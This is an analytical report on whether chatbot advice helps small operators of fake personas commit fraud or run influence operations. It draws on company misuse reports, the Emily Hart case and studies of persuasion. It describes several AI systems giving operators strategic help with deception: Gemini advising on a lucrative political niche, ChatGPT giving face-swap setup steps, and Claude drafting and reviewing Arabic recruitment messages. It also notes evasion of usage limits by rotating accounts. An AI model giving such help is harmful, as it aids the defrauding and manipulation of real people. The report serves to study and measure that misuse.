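# Does advice from language models help small operators of fake personas defraud or persuade people?

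## What would count as uplift for a person running a fake persona

A fake persona is an invented online identity that someone presents as a real person. It has a name, a face, a biography and usually a stream of posts. People who write to it believe they are corresponding with the person it depicts. The trick is older than the internet, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, mentions nineteenth-century scams conducted by letter and telegram.

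General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text on request. One person can now ask a chatbot to write everything a fake persona posts, and can also ask it what sort of character to invent, whom to target and how to make money from it. It is hard to say how much that advice adds without first defining what counts as an improvement, both for someone who wants money and for someone who wants votes.

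### Personas, fraud and influence

Below, "persona" means only a character that an operator passes off as a real person. This excludes some AI influencers. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) defines an AI influencer as a computer-generated character that posts, gathers followers and endorses brands as a human creator would, although no such person exists. If the audience knows this, the character is closer to a cartoon mascot than to a fraud. The definition of "persona" also excludes "ghost creators", a business covered in *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026). It made money from sensational political videos with AI writing and paid actors, but the actors were real people.

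A small operator is one person, or a handful, running personas without the staff and budget of a state or a large company. Persona fraud means getting money from people by deceiving them about who they are dealing with. An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shift opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. Definitions of influence operations vary a little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes Claude, defines them as efforts to manipulate public discourse with intent to deceive or covertly influence, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* requires only that the effort rely "in part or in whole on covert activity". Concealment matters in both definitions, so a partisan who posts nonsense under their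 own name is not running an influence operation.

The same persona can serve profit and politics at once. A medical student in India, whom KQED interviewed, used right-wing posts to draw followers to an invented conservative woman called Emily Hart and, according to NDTV, sold many of them subscriptions to softcore images. Anthropic banned a single operator in Kenya who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts praising a government minister, made to look like spontaneous public comment. The operator used the same template to promote retail brands. So an operator's tools don't show whether they are a fraudster or a propagandist. Success at one is also poor evidence of success at the other, since people who paid for Emily Hart's pictures may already have shared her opinions.

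### Advice, content and automation

An assistant can help someone running a fake persona in three ways, which news coverage tends not to distinguish. Strategic advice covers which audience to target, what character to play, which platform to use, how to earn money and how to fix problems. Content generation produces the posts, images, translations and replies that the audience sees. Automation lets software post or reply without a person handling each message.

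All three appear in a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait". The scam very likely ran from Cambodia and, with several departments, was too large to count as a small operator. Its workers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and to translate messages to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist handled the first enquiries by itself. The staff also asked for guidance on running the business, mostly on routine matters such as how to update the website. At least one user, who gave their occupation as "scammer", asked for tax advice.

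The mix can be quite different for small operators, who may use a model heavily for content and automation but little for advice. Anthropic describes one person in a rural district of Bangladesh whose program requested invented news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts, while a second script queued the resulting videos for YouTube. Anthropic reports no request for advice on whom to address, and the operator seems to have had firm views on that already. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic says the operator had settled the political messages before turning to Claude.

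Advice and content can overlap. Someone who asks for "a post that retired soldiers will like" has chosen the audience but lets the assistant choose the angle, so the post contains a little strategic advice. The sensible test is which decisions the operator would otherwise have had to make alone. If the assistant picks the audience or the character, it is giving advice, even if it only writes a post.

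### Uplift as a difference

If an operator earns 500 dollars in a month with an assistant but would have earned 400 dollars that month without it, the uplift is 100 dollars, or 25 percent of what the operator would have made anyway. Counting the full 500 dollars as uplift would overstate the assistant's effect.

The 400 dollars is the counterfactual, or what the operator would have earned without the AI. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it, most cleanly by giving the tool to some people at random and withholding it from others. They also have to decide what "without" means. An operator who loses access to ChatGPT still has search engines, how-to guides and rivals to copy. If researchers compared the 500 dollars with the earnings of someone who lacked those too, say 150 dollars, the apparent uplift would rise to 350 dollars, but most of that would come from help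 that was available before the assistant.

Even the accurate figure of 100 dollars includes the effect of everything the assistant did. Attributing any of it to advice requires another comparison, in which the same operator uses an assistant that writes on request but offers no guidance.

Researchers on influence have been calling for comparisons of this kind. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a think tank at the French business school SKEMA, argues that the only rigorous test of an online influence campaign is how far people's behaviour departs from what they would probably have done without it. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for a baseline, a record of how things stood before the technology arrived. It reviews 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information.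 Nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off laboratory studies on narrow topics. The fears expressed in the rest may well be justified, but those publications don't measure how much difference generative AI made.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute uses "uplift studies" only for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model over another. The paper also distinguishes uplift from a "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. That distinction matters here because an assistant can give bad advice. If an operator made 500 dollars with the assistant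 but would have made 600 without it, the effect of the assistant was a loss of 100 dollars.

Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". In fraud, the operator's gain roughly matches the harm, because every dollar the operator takes is a dollar someone else loses. In politics, the two can be unrelated. For example, a marketer with a paying client may earn more by delivering twice as many posts, even if the posts persuade no one.

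### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. It introduced these measures for computer break-ins, but they also apply fairly well to fake personas. Speed is how quickly the operator finishes a task, scale is how many personas or targets the operator can handle, and depth is how far the operation gets with each target, which could range from a first reply to months of trust.

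Speed is the easiest of these to demonstrate and to overrate. If an assistant lets an operator take the same 400 dollars in 10 hours instead of 40, the operator's hourly return rises from 10 dollars to 40, but the victims lose no more than before. Harm grows only if the operator uses the 30 spare hours to deceive more people. Anthropic writes of automated attacks that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". On its analysis, automation cuts the attacker's costs but leaves the possible payoffs largely unchanged. Anthropic adds that lower costs make more targets worthwhile, which is how saved time could lead to more harm.

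Producing more content can help a person running a fake persona reach a larger audience, but it doesn't guarantee one. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) note that researchers had expected AI to make influence campaigns more sophisticated, but the documented gains were in the speed and scale of production. Lai and colleagues call the relation between production and audience "complex and nonlinear", so more production does not bring a matching rise in audience.

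### Money taken, opinions changed, people reached

Financial loss is the easiest of the possible outcomes to measure. Lai and colleagues point out that authorities were counting online scams well before generative AI existed, because fraud is illegal and causes financial loss. Those counts miss victims who never report, but they provide a baseline. No such series exists for influence operations, where most of the earlier work consists of separate case studies that nobody compiled systematically.

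A political operator ultimately wants to change people's opinions. Measuring that change requires asking people what they think and comparing their answers with those of a similar group who never met the persona. Reach, the number of people who saw the material, is far easier to collect, so most reports mainly give reach. SKEMA Publika treats such platform figures as intermediate variables, useful only to the extent that they help estimate a change in behaviour. They are also easy to fake. Anthropic found a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters with a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive; one request was for a million.

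### The three stages of a scam

OpenAI divides the work of fraud into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact with a stranger. One group of investment scammers replied to Facebook posts about golf, often by American men in their forties who worked in medicine. Others have used text messages or advertisements. The zing stirs an emotion that makes the target easier to manipulate. In a romance scam that emotion is attraction, and in other scams it may be greed or fear of an unpaid bill. In the sting, the scammers take the target's money. In "Date Bait", they demanded a series of invented fees, ending with a large final payment.

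Total earnings show little about where an assistant helped, because it could have helped at any of these stages. Suppose the operator who made 500 dollars contacted 1,000 people, 50 replied, and five of them paid 100 dollars each. Without the assistant, only four would have paid, for a total of 400 dollars. The operator might have contacted only 800 people, clumsier messages might have drawn 40 replies instead of 50, or one victim might have grown suspicious at the end. In the first case the assistant helped the operator reach more people, in the second it improved the writing, and in the third it may have given useful advice.

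For the first stage, OpenAI judges that a scam's method of distribution plays a significant part in its success, regardless of how much the operation used AI.

### The Breakout Scale

Influence operations leave no record of success comparable to a bank transfer in a fraud, so investigators commonly grade them by how far their material spread. Their usual tool is Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which sets out six categories that an observer can assign from public evidence while an operation is still running.

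| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media: mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

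Anthropic put the Kenyan posts in Category One because they spread only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. An operation can receive a high grade even if its social media posts get little engagement. OpenAI placed an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because some regional news sites had carried its articles, though its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions.

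Brookings, which published the scale, explains that it lets analysts gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. This makes the scale convenient, but it is also its main weakness as a measure of uplift. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* objects that the scale suits operations that seek viral attention and fits badly where the aim is to build relationships. A persona that spends a year winning the confidence of thirty people in one forum would be in Category One, even if it changed all thirty votes. EU DisinfoLab, a research group on disinformation, has compared several other measures, but they use different terms for what they measure.

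### Reading the numbers

Experiments on persuasion and fraud commonly report results in percentage points, which measure the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy rises from 40 to 44 percent, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10 percent of its former level. Changes on opinion scales from 0 to 100 are also reported in points, so a move from 50 to 53 is 3 points.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 20 of 100 people send money to one persona and 10 of 100 send money to another, the odds are 20 to 80 (0.25) for the first and 10 to 90 (about 0.11) for the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. People were only twice as likely to send money to the first persona, so an odds ratio of 2.25 does not mean "2.25 times as likely". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the event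 is rare.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. Researchers calculate a 95 percent interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. An estimated uplift of 100 dollars is good evidence of a gain if the interval runs from 80 to 120 dollars. If it runs from minus 20 to 220 dollars, the result is compatible with a large gain, no gain, or a small loss.

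## The view that advice supplies what a beginner lacks

Someone with no experience who wants to make money from a fake persona can already produce posts and pictures for almost nothing, but so can everyone else with the same idea. On this view, the beginner lacks judgment about whom to address, what persona those people would like and how to get them to pay. Experienced operators learned these things by failing. A beginner can now ask a chatbot and, if the advice is good, avoid some of those failures.

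The argument for this view is sensible. A persona's income is roughly the number of people who see it, times the share who pay, times the amount each of them pays. Making posts easier to write mostly raises the first number. The choice of audience affects all three, because some groups share posts more eagerly, pay more readily and have more to spend. Doubling the number of posts earns an operator nothing if the audience never pays. If the view is right, beginners should also gain more from advice than experts, who would have chosen well anyway. Randomised trials of business advice can test that prediction. The case that has done most to make the view popular can't test it, because it is a single case.

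### The Emily Hart case

A 22-year-old medical student in northern India, known by the pseudonym "Sam", wanted money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States. He thought a part-time job would bring in barely 100 dollars a month. According to KQED's podcast episode *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, he instead coached people in fitness online, sold study notes for the American medical licensing exam and made AI-generated videos for YouTube. He also tried drop shipping, which means selling goods that a supplier sends straight to the customer. His earlier ventures failed, according to The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model*.

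Sam then posted AI-generated pictures of attractive women, which also failed to find an audience. According to a transcript reviewed by WIRED, whose reporter Ej Dickson broke the story in April 2026, Google's chatbot Gemini next warned him that a generic "hot girl" would be competing with a million others. The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026) reports that Sam suggested ways to make the woman more appealing, and Gemini recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche", meaning supporters of Donald Trump and his slogan "Make America Great Again". Its reasons were that conservatives, especially older American men, often have more money to spend and are more loyal. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) adds that Gemini called the niche a "cheat code".

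Emily Hart appeared on Instagram in January 2026 as a blonde nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City. Her pictures showed her drinking beer, ice fishing and firing guns, with captions against abortion, immigration and liberals. Sam told WIRED this was "rage bait", since angry comments from liberals also spread the posts. He told KQED that the account took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers and one more week to reach 14,000 or 15,000. He sold T-shirts mocking Democrats and subscriptions on Fanvue, an adult-content site that allows AI-generated models. He said he made a few thousand dollars a month for 30 to 50 minutes of work a day. Instagram banned the account in February for "fraudulent" activity.

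Sam's case fits this view well. He had cheap content before he had a good plan, and it earned him little. After he changed the audience and the character, his earnings rose within weeks.

He also made a liberal counterpart to Emily, with dyed red hair, a nose ring and a coffee cup in a fashionable part of Brooklyn, but she flopped. Sam blames the audience, saying that liberals recognise AI images and ignore them. Dickson told KQED that the liberal woman was generic and less fully worked out than Emily. Dickson's explanation is that Trump's online supporters have a much stronger visual style, and a red cap and a flag bikini are easy to draw. The operator and presumably the tools were the same, but the character and the audience both differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the flop.

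### Who supplied what

Even if the choice of audience made Emily Hart a success, that success may not be due to Gemini, because the persona combined ideas and labour from several places.

| Part of the operation | Where it came from, on Sam's and Dickson's accounts |
|---|---|
| Idea of a pro-Trump AI woman | An existing persona Sam saw on Instagram |
| Move from an Indian to an American audience | Sam, after an Indian version failed |
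| Insistence on a personality | Gemini |
| Name, job and home town | Gemini |
| Conservative niche | Gemini's recommendation, but Sam's first messages pointed the same way |
| Ordinary images | Google's image generator |
| Explicit images | Grok, a different company's AI model |
| Captions and video format | Sam, who studied Trump supporters and popular trends |
| Replies to paying subscribers | Fanvue's automatic reply feature, at least in part |

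Sam got the idea from a rival he saw on Instagram, an AI-generated blonde soldier who posed with Trump and had an enormous following. He doesn't name her, but she sounds much like Jessica Foster, an invented soldier who had gained more than a million followers in four months by the time The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered her in March. Anyone with an Instagram account could see that Trump supporters would follow such a woman, so Sam didn't need a chatbot to find that out.

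But Sam first tried an Indian equivalent of her, and gave up because the images looked fake and because, he says, Indian men don't spend money online as Americans do. According to KQED, he then built Emily as a fairly generic American nurse, and only later gave her strong political opinions. He had a successful example and twice copied the wrong parts of it, which is probably the best evidence in the story for the value of advice. A beginner may well notice that a rival is succeeding without understanding why, and a chatbot can point out the reason.

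But Sam could also have learned this from his audience. The first four or five private messages Emily received came from men in their sixties and seventies who supported Trump, and Sam had already seen the soldier. It is hard to believe that he would have kept Emily a politically neutral nurse for long. Gemini's recommendation may have saved him some days or weeks of experimenting. That is a real gain for someone whose account lasted only until February, but it is much smaller than his whole income.

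He also knew the country he was writing for. He had grown up on American sitcoms and video games, followed American politics and joked with his friends about Trump supporters. Dickson thinks only someone really interested in American culture could have pulled off the scheme. Gemini was less reliable, at least on the persona's background. Emily's home in New York City helped make Dickson suspicious, because she doubted that such an openly conservative woman would choose to live there, though Emily's followers don't seem to have minded.

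Sam's posting methods may have mattered as much as his choice of audience. He adapted an old TikTok trend into a format that made people replay his videos, which led Instagram to show them more widely. He told KQED that his ordinary videos got 200 or 300 views, while those in this format got between 10,000 and 50,000. That is at least thirty times as many, though the persona and her politics were the same. Gemini may have helped too, since Dickson says Sam spent a lot of time with it perfecting his craft, but Sam traces the format to the trend and not to the chatbot.

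One success is also weak evidence of how often such advice works. Dickson came across many accounts like Emily's, and their owners could have asked a chatbot the same question. Those who followed its advice and earned nothing are less likely to appear in a magazine story. The advice also loses value as more people receive it. Gemini recommended the conservative niche partly on the grounds that the general market was crowded, but if a chatbot sends every beginner to the same niche, that niche will soon be crowded too.

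### Where the accounts disagree

The published versions of the story differ on the order of events, which affects how much credit Gemini's advice deserves. In WIRED's version, as ThePrint and The Daily Beast relay it, generic pictures failed, Gemini recommended conservatives, and Sam created Emily for them, so its advice led him to his audience. In KQED's version, Emily already existed and older Trump supporters were already writing to her when she became political, so the advice confirmed what Sam could see from their messages. Both versions could be partly right if he consulted Gemini more than once, as he seems to have done.

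It is also unclear when Sam tried the liberal version. ThePrint mentions it as part of the trial and error before he found the right audience, while KQED places it after Emily's success, as an attempt to repeat it. If the liberal version came first, Sam already had his own evidence against targeting liberals when he settled on a conservative audience, and Gemini's advice was less useful.

His figures are not very consistent either. He told WIRED that every short video got 3 million or 5 million views, but he told KQED that his ordinary videos got 200 or 300. The higher figures may describe his best week, since he also mentioned a total of 20 million views around that time, but they can't describe every video. After the story appeared, ThePrint found a user on X who objected that the account had only 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. Instagram had banned Emily by then, so this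 person may have been looking at a different page.

The advice is the best-documented part of the story, because WIRED reviewed the transcript. The evidence for Sam's audience and income is largely what he has told reporters. Even if his account is accurate, the figure of "a few thousand dollars a month" covers a very short period, because he started in January and lost his main source of customers in February.

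A Google spokesperson first told WIRED that Gemini is meant to give neutral responses that favour no political viewpoint. The company later told The Independent that in WIRED's examples someone had asked Gemini "how to reach an audience with specific political beliefs", and it "responded accordingly". In that later statement Google didn't deny that Gemini gave the advice, but its account suggests that the politics came from Sam, which agrees with The Independent's report that he supplied the options. In that case Gemini chose one of his ideas, which is still strategic advice and can be valuable if the choice is good.

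### Whether Sam's customers were deceived

Whether Sam committed persona fraud depends on what his customers knew. He says he told Emily's paying subscribers she was AI-generated. Some replied that they had guessed and would support her anyway, because she supported Trump. WIRED also reported that few of the fans cared whether she was real. Sam denies scamming anyone, but the OECD's entry in a database of AI incidents is titled *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026).

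Sam's defence covers only some of the money, because by his own account he told people the truth after they had subscribed, though before they spent "too much". They had come from an Instagram account with no AI label, so some of them probably paid the first fee believing Emily was a real nurse. A man who kept tipping after he learned the truth was buying a fantasy, which is legal and fairly common. But Sam may not have told everyone. Dickson says that men who had bought Emily's videos kept asking whether she was real, and then described their loneliness and their failing marriages. She thinks Sam felt guilty about deceiving them.

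An unknown part of Sam's income came from customers who knew what they were buying, so a measure of uplift should not count all of it as the proceeds of fraud. If Gemini's advice raised his income, it raised what he took from both informed and deceived customers, and the harm it did is smaller than the money it earned him. The political side is different because Emily's Instagram followers received no disclosure at all, and most never paid for anything.

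### Help with a technical obstacle

A beginner may have a good plan but get stuck on the equipment. Live video is a common difficulty for anyone running a fake persona, because the invented person has to appear on a call. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio whose dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas in two weeks, but which still had to recruit real people to make video calls. Operators may be able to avoid this with software that swaps faces in real time, if they can get it to work.

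OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a request for this kind of help in an operation the company named "Silver Lining Playbook". The operation used a small set of accounts that probably originated in China, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). The users had ChatGPT write emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, and often used the emails to try to move the conversation to a video call or messaging app. One user gave ChatGPT a computer's specifications and asked for step-by-step, non-technical instructions for installing face-swapping software. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that the answer drew on the software's public website and documentation.

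So the information was already available to anyone who could follow it. The request for non-technical language suggests that this user couldn't, or didn't want to try. ChatGPT could help such a person a great deal, since instructions they can't follow are nearly useless to them. A more patient user might have found a video tutorial or a friend who knew about computers, and for that user ChatGPT would have saved only an afternoon. Installing the software is also only an early step toward fooling a state official on a call.

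### Whether the claim about hacking carries over

The boldest claim that AI makes up for inexperience is about hacking. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. In one of its cases, a single person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a website where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month. If AI can do this for amateur hackers, one might expect it to help amateur con artists as much.

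The hacking cases show that AI can carry out skilled work for people who couldn't do it themselves, but they are much weaker evidence that AI can tell people what work is worth doing. Anthropic adds that the hackers still chose their own targets and decided how to make money from what they stole. On this view, beginners with fake personas get decisions very much like these wrong, rather than lacking labour or tools.

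Hacking also gives quick, clear feedback, because another program can check whether malware gets past antivirus software. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rewrote their malware repeatedly until security products stopped detecting it. Nobody can test a fake nurse this way. Her creator has to post the pictures, wait, and then guess whether a poor response came from the character, the caption, the time of day or Instagram's ranking system. A chatbot that recommends an audience is relying on general knowledge about people, and no program can check whether its recommendation is right.

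Anthropic's findings on influence operations are far less dramatic than its findings on hacking. Most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the operations with the widest genuine reach used state media. If AI advice had supplied what beginners lack in deception, more lone operators would probably have real audiences. This evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic stopped several operations before they had time to find an audience.

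A year earlier, Witts (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company had shut down more than 40 networks engaged in hacking, scams and propaganda, and had concluded that ChatGPT made their existing work more efficient without giving them new capabilities. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this conclusion can't refute Anthropic's claim about hacking in 2026. Neither company offers a random sample. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are likely to be the ones where AI made the most difference.

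One of those cases does suggest that a model can supply a missing skill in deception. An operator working in Chinese wanted to recruit informants in Syria but knew no Arabic. Anthropic believes with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude drafted the approaches in the regional dialect and translated the replies. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deceptive messages for dialect, military vocabulary and the recipients' psychology. Unlike the translation, which was content, this review was advice, and without it the operator would have had to find an Arabic speaker or send the messages unchecked. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to inform.

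Sam already knew about the United States from years of watching American television and following American politics. An operator who knew nothing about the country would have learned much more from Gemini, but would also have been less likely to notice when its advice was wrong.

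## The view that the gain comes from cheap content, not advice

Sam had opinions about Trump supporters before he consulted Gemini, but without an image generator he would have had to hire someone to pose as a blonde American nurse firing a gun, or steal a stranger's pictures. The rival view treats his case as typical. Operators usually know what they want to say, because partisans already have their politics and fraudsters can copy recent scams that worked. They lack time and often don't know the languages they need, and a model can write the content quickly in those languages for very little money.

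People who work on propaganda tend to describe AI as a cheaper way to produce content rather than a source of advice. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the elections of 2024, including fact-checkers, political consultants and influencers. They found that AI mainly made propagandists more efficient, by helping them work across languages and formats and by making repeated messages harder to detect. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, says that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns. But the interviewees in Taiwan were people who fight propaganda, who see the posts but rarely the planning, so they could easily miss advice that propagandists got from AI.

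Better evidence would come from what operators ask for, and from what happens to their output when they start using a model.

### How much work a model saves

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated the saving when GPT-4 was new. Press reports on Russian propaganda employers suggested that workers earned roughly $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 short posts an hour. Musser calculated an average cost of about 44 cents a post from these figures.

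An operator who uses a model checks drafts instead of writing posts. The saving depends on how much faster checking is than writing, and on the share of drafts that are usable. Suppose checking is five times as fast and half the drafts are usable. Each usable post then takes two checks on average, or two fifths of the time it takes to write one. If fewer than one draft in five were usable, the operator would do better to write the posts by hand. Across a wide range of assumptions, Musser found that this break-even share averaged about 25 percent, and that a highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70 percent. Models have improved so much since 2023 that few operators now need to worry about falling below the break-even share.

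These savings are large for a state but small for one person. Musser calculates that a propagandist who posts 10 million times could save more than 3 million dollars. A small operator who needs 50 posts saves about 15 of the 22 dollars they would cost to write by hand, at 44 cents each. The time saved matters more to that operator, because one person takes two to ten hours to write 50 posts at the rates in Musser's sources, and a chatbot can write them in minutes.

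Musser also points out that writing the material may cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding channels for it. If writing makes up a fifth of an operation's costs, a 70 percent saving on it lowers the total by only 14 percent.

### Two operators who knew what they wanted

The Bangladeshi operator who used a program to request invented news from Claude obtained at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, according to Anthropic. That is about 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. The stories favoured the Awami League, which lost power in the uprising of July 2024, and called its opponents foreign agents.

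The operator then converted the stories to audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. This format suited the intended audience, rural supporters of the party who had limited literacy. In notes, the operator asked for news that was "hot and aggressive" and simple, "so even village people understand".

One person could probably have written the text without AI. At half an hour each, 300 invented stories would take 150 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Illustrating them would have been much harder, although the operator could have stolen photographs. Claude couldn't make the pictures, and Anthropic thinks the operator probably entered the descriptions into another company's model.

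The operator in Kenya did even more of the work, supplying the topic, talking points and hashtags, and often a set of drafts, for Claude to turn into batches of 50 posts that sounded human. Some posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others said the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. When the operator reused the template for a retail promotion, every fifth post contained a link. Anthropic concludes that Claude was mainly useful for producing many posts and making them seem authentic, because the operator had already settled the core messages.

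Both cases fit the view that models matter for the labour they supply, and the Kenyan one also shows how easy it is to overstate the uplift. The operator already had 50 drafts and could have posted them unchanged. The operator might also have paid local influencers to spread the message, which Anthropic describes as a common practice in Kenya. Claude therefore improved posts that would probably have existed in some form anyway.

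Anthropic also sees only what people ask Claude. It found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, so the operator may have asked ChatGPT for advice before ordering posts from Claude. Some of Anthropic's other cases involve planning. Iranian state-linked institutions had Claude write campaign plans, design systems of personas and build databases of targets. These institutions had staff and experience, while the lone operators in Kenya and Bangladesh mostly ordered content. This pattern fits neither view well, because beginners should want the most guidance under the first view and experienced propagandists should need very little under the second.

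### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), which shares its title with the interview study, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. Around 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles instead. Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the text stopped matching its sources word for word, and because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a statement that GPT-3 had generated the article.

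The comparison covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that drop as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative.

An increase of this size is surprising, because copying an article already takes almost no effort. The likely explanation is that copying worked only with sources that already had the right slant. With GPT-3, the operators could take stories from Fox News, or from Russian state media in translation, and have the model add cynicism about Ukraine and NATO. So the model saved them little typing, but it let them use far more source material.

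Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a broader range of topics. They used a statistical model to divide each article among 28 topics and calculated the entropy of the division, which is zero when an article is entirely about one topic and rises as it is spread more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is an imperfect measure of a site's breadth because it describes the mixture within each article, so a site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The wider choice of sources is more convincing evidence. A separate analysis also found more coverage of guns and crime, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

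To test whether quality fell, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site switched to GPT-3 and ten published after. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles came from established partisan outlets, so GPT-3's versions roughly matched human writing while the site's output more than doubled.

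This is probably the best evidence for the view, since it compares the same operation before and after it started using a language model. But it covers only one site, DC Weekly, which was not a small operator, and it has no comparison site. Wack and colleagues also can't rule out that the operators made other changes in the same week.

The site also used AI for more than writing. The published notes show that a model gave source articles a score, such as 75, and explained why each story was important. Wack and colleagues presume that the operators used these scores to choose what to publish. If they did, the model was giving modest strategic advice. The operators made the larger decisions themselves, instructing the model to favour Republicans and criticise American support for the war.

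### Whether cheap text persuades

An earlier experiment suggested that a model could write propaganda nearly as persuasive as the original. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating its main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three versions. They then asked respondents whether they agreed with the main point.

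| What people read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all versions | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written instructions, best of three versions | 52.7% |

The original articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points and those by GPT-3 raised it by 19.1, so most of the effect required very little human work. A person still had to decide what the articles should argue. A little editing closed most of the remaining gap, as one would expect if the operator supplies the judgment and the model does the writing.

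The figure of 52.7 percent counts only the version of each article that did best in the survey itself, and some of those versions probably did well by luck. A propagandist would have to choose versions without seeing those results, and would probably get a lower figure. All the figures also describe people who had just read an article because a survey asked them to, while a fake persona has to attract its readers first.

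Personas mostly post short messages, and a model can write those convincingly too. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a later study of AI-written disinformation, describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues with 697 people, who were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. GPT-3 is now a very old model. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), surveying the field in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, note later work in which language models wrote more persuasive text than humans did. Models also make it easy to produce content in volume. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review of research since 2023, cites a test in which publicly available models rapidly produced 102 blog articles of tailored health disinformation.

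### Pictures on Facebook

For operators who can write but can't draw or take photographs, image generators may have made a bigger difference than chatbots. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, commonly of log cabins, children or Jesus. In April 2024 the median Page had 81,000 followers, and one picture of a kitchen drew 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023. Spam Pages sent people to websites full of advertisements, while scam Pages tried to sell products that didn't exist or to collect personal details.

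DiResta and Goldstein found that several Pages older than the image generators posted more often once the tools became available, and moved from links to eye-catching pictures. Pages with no clear connection to each other used near-identical captions and sometimes the same images, which suggests that their owners got their ideas by imitation, as Sam did at first.

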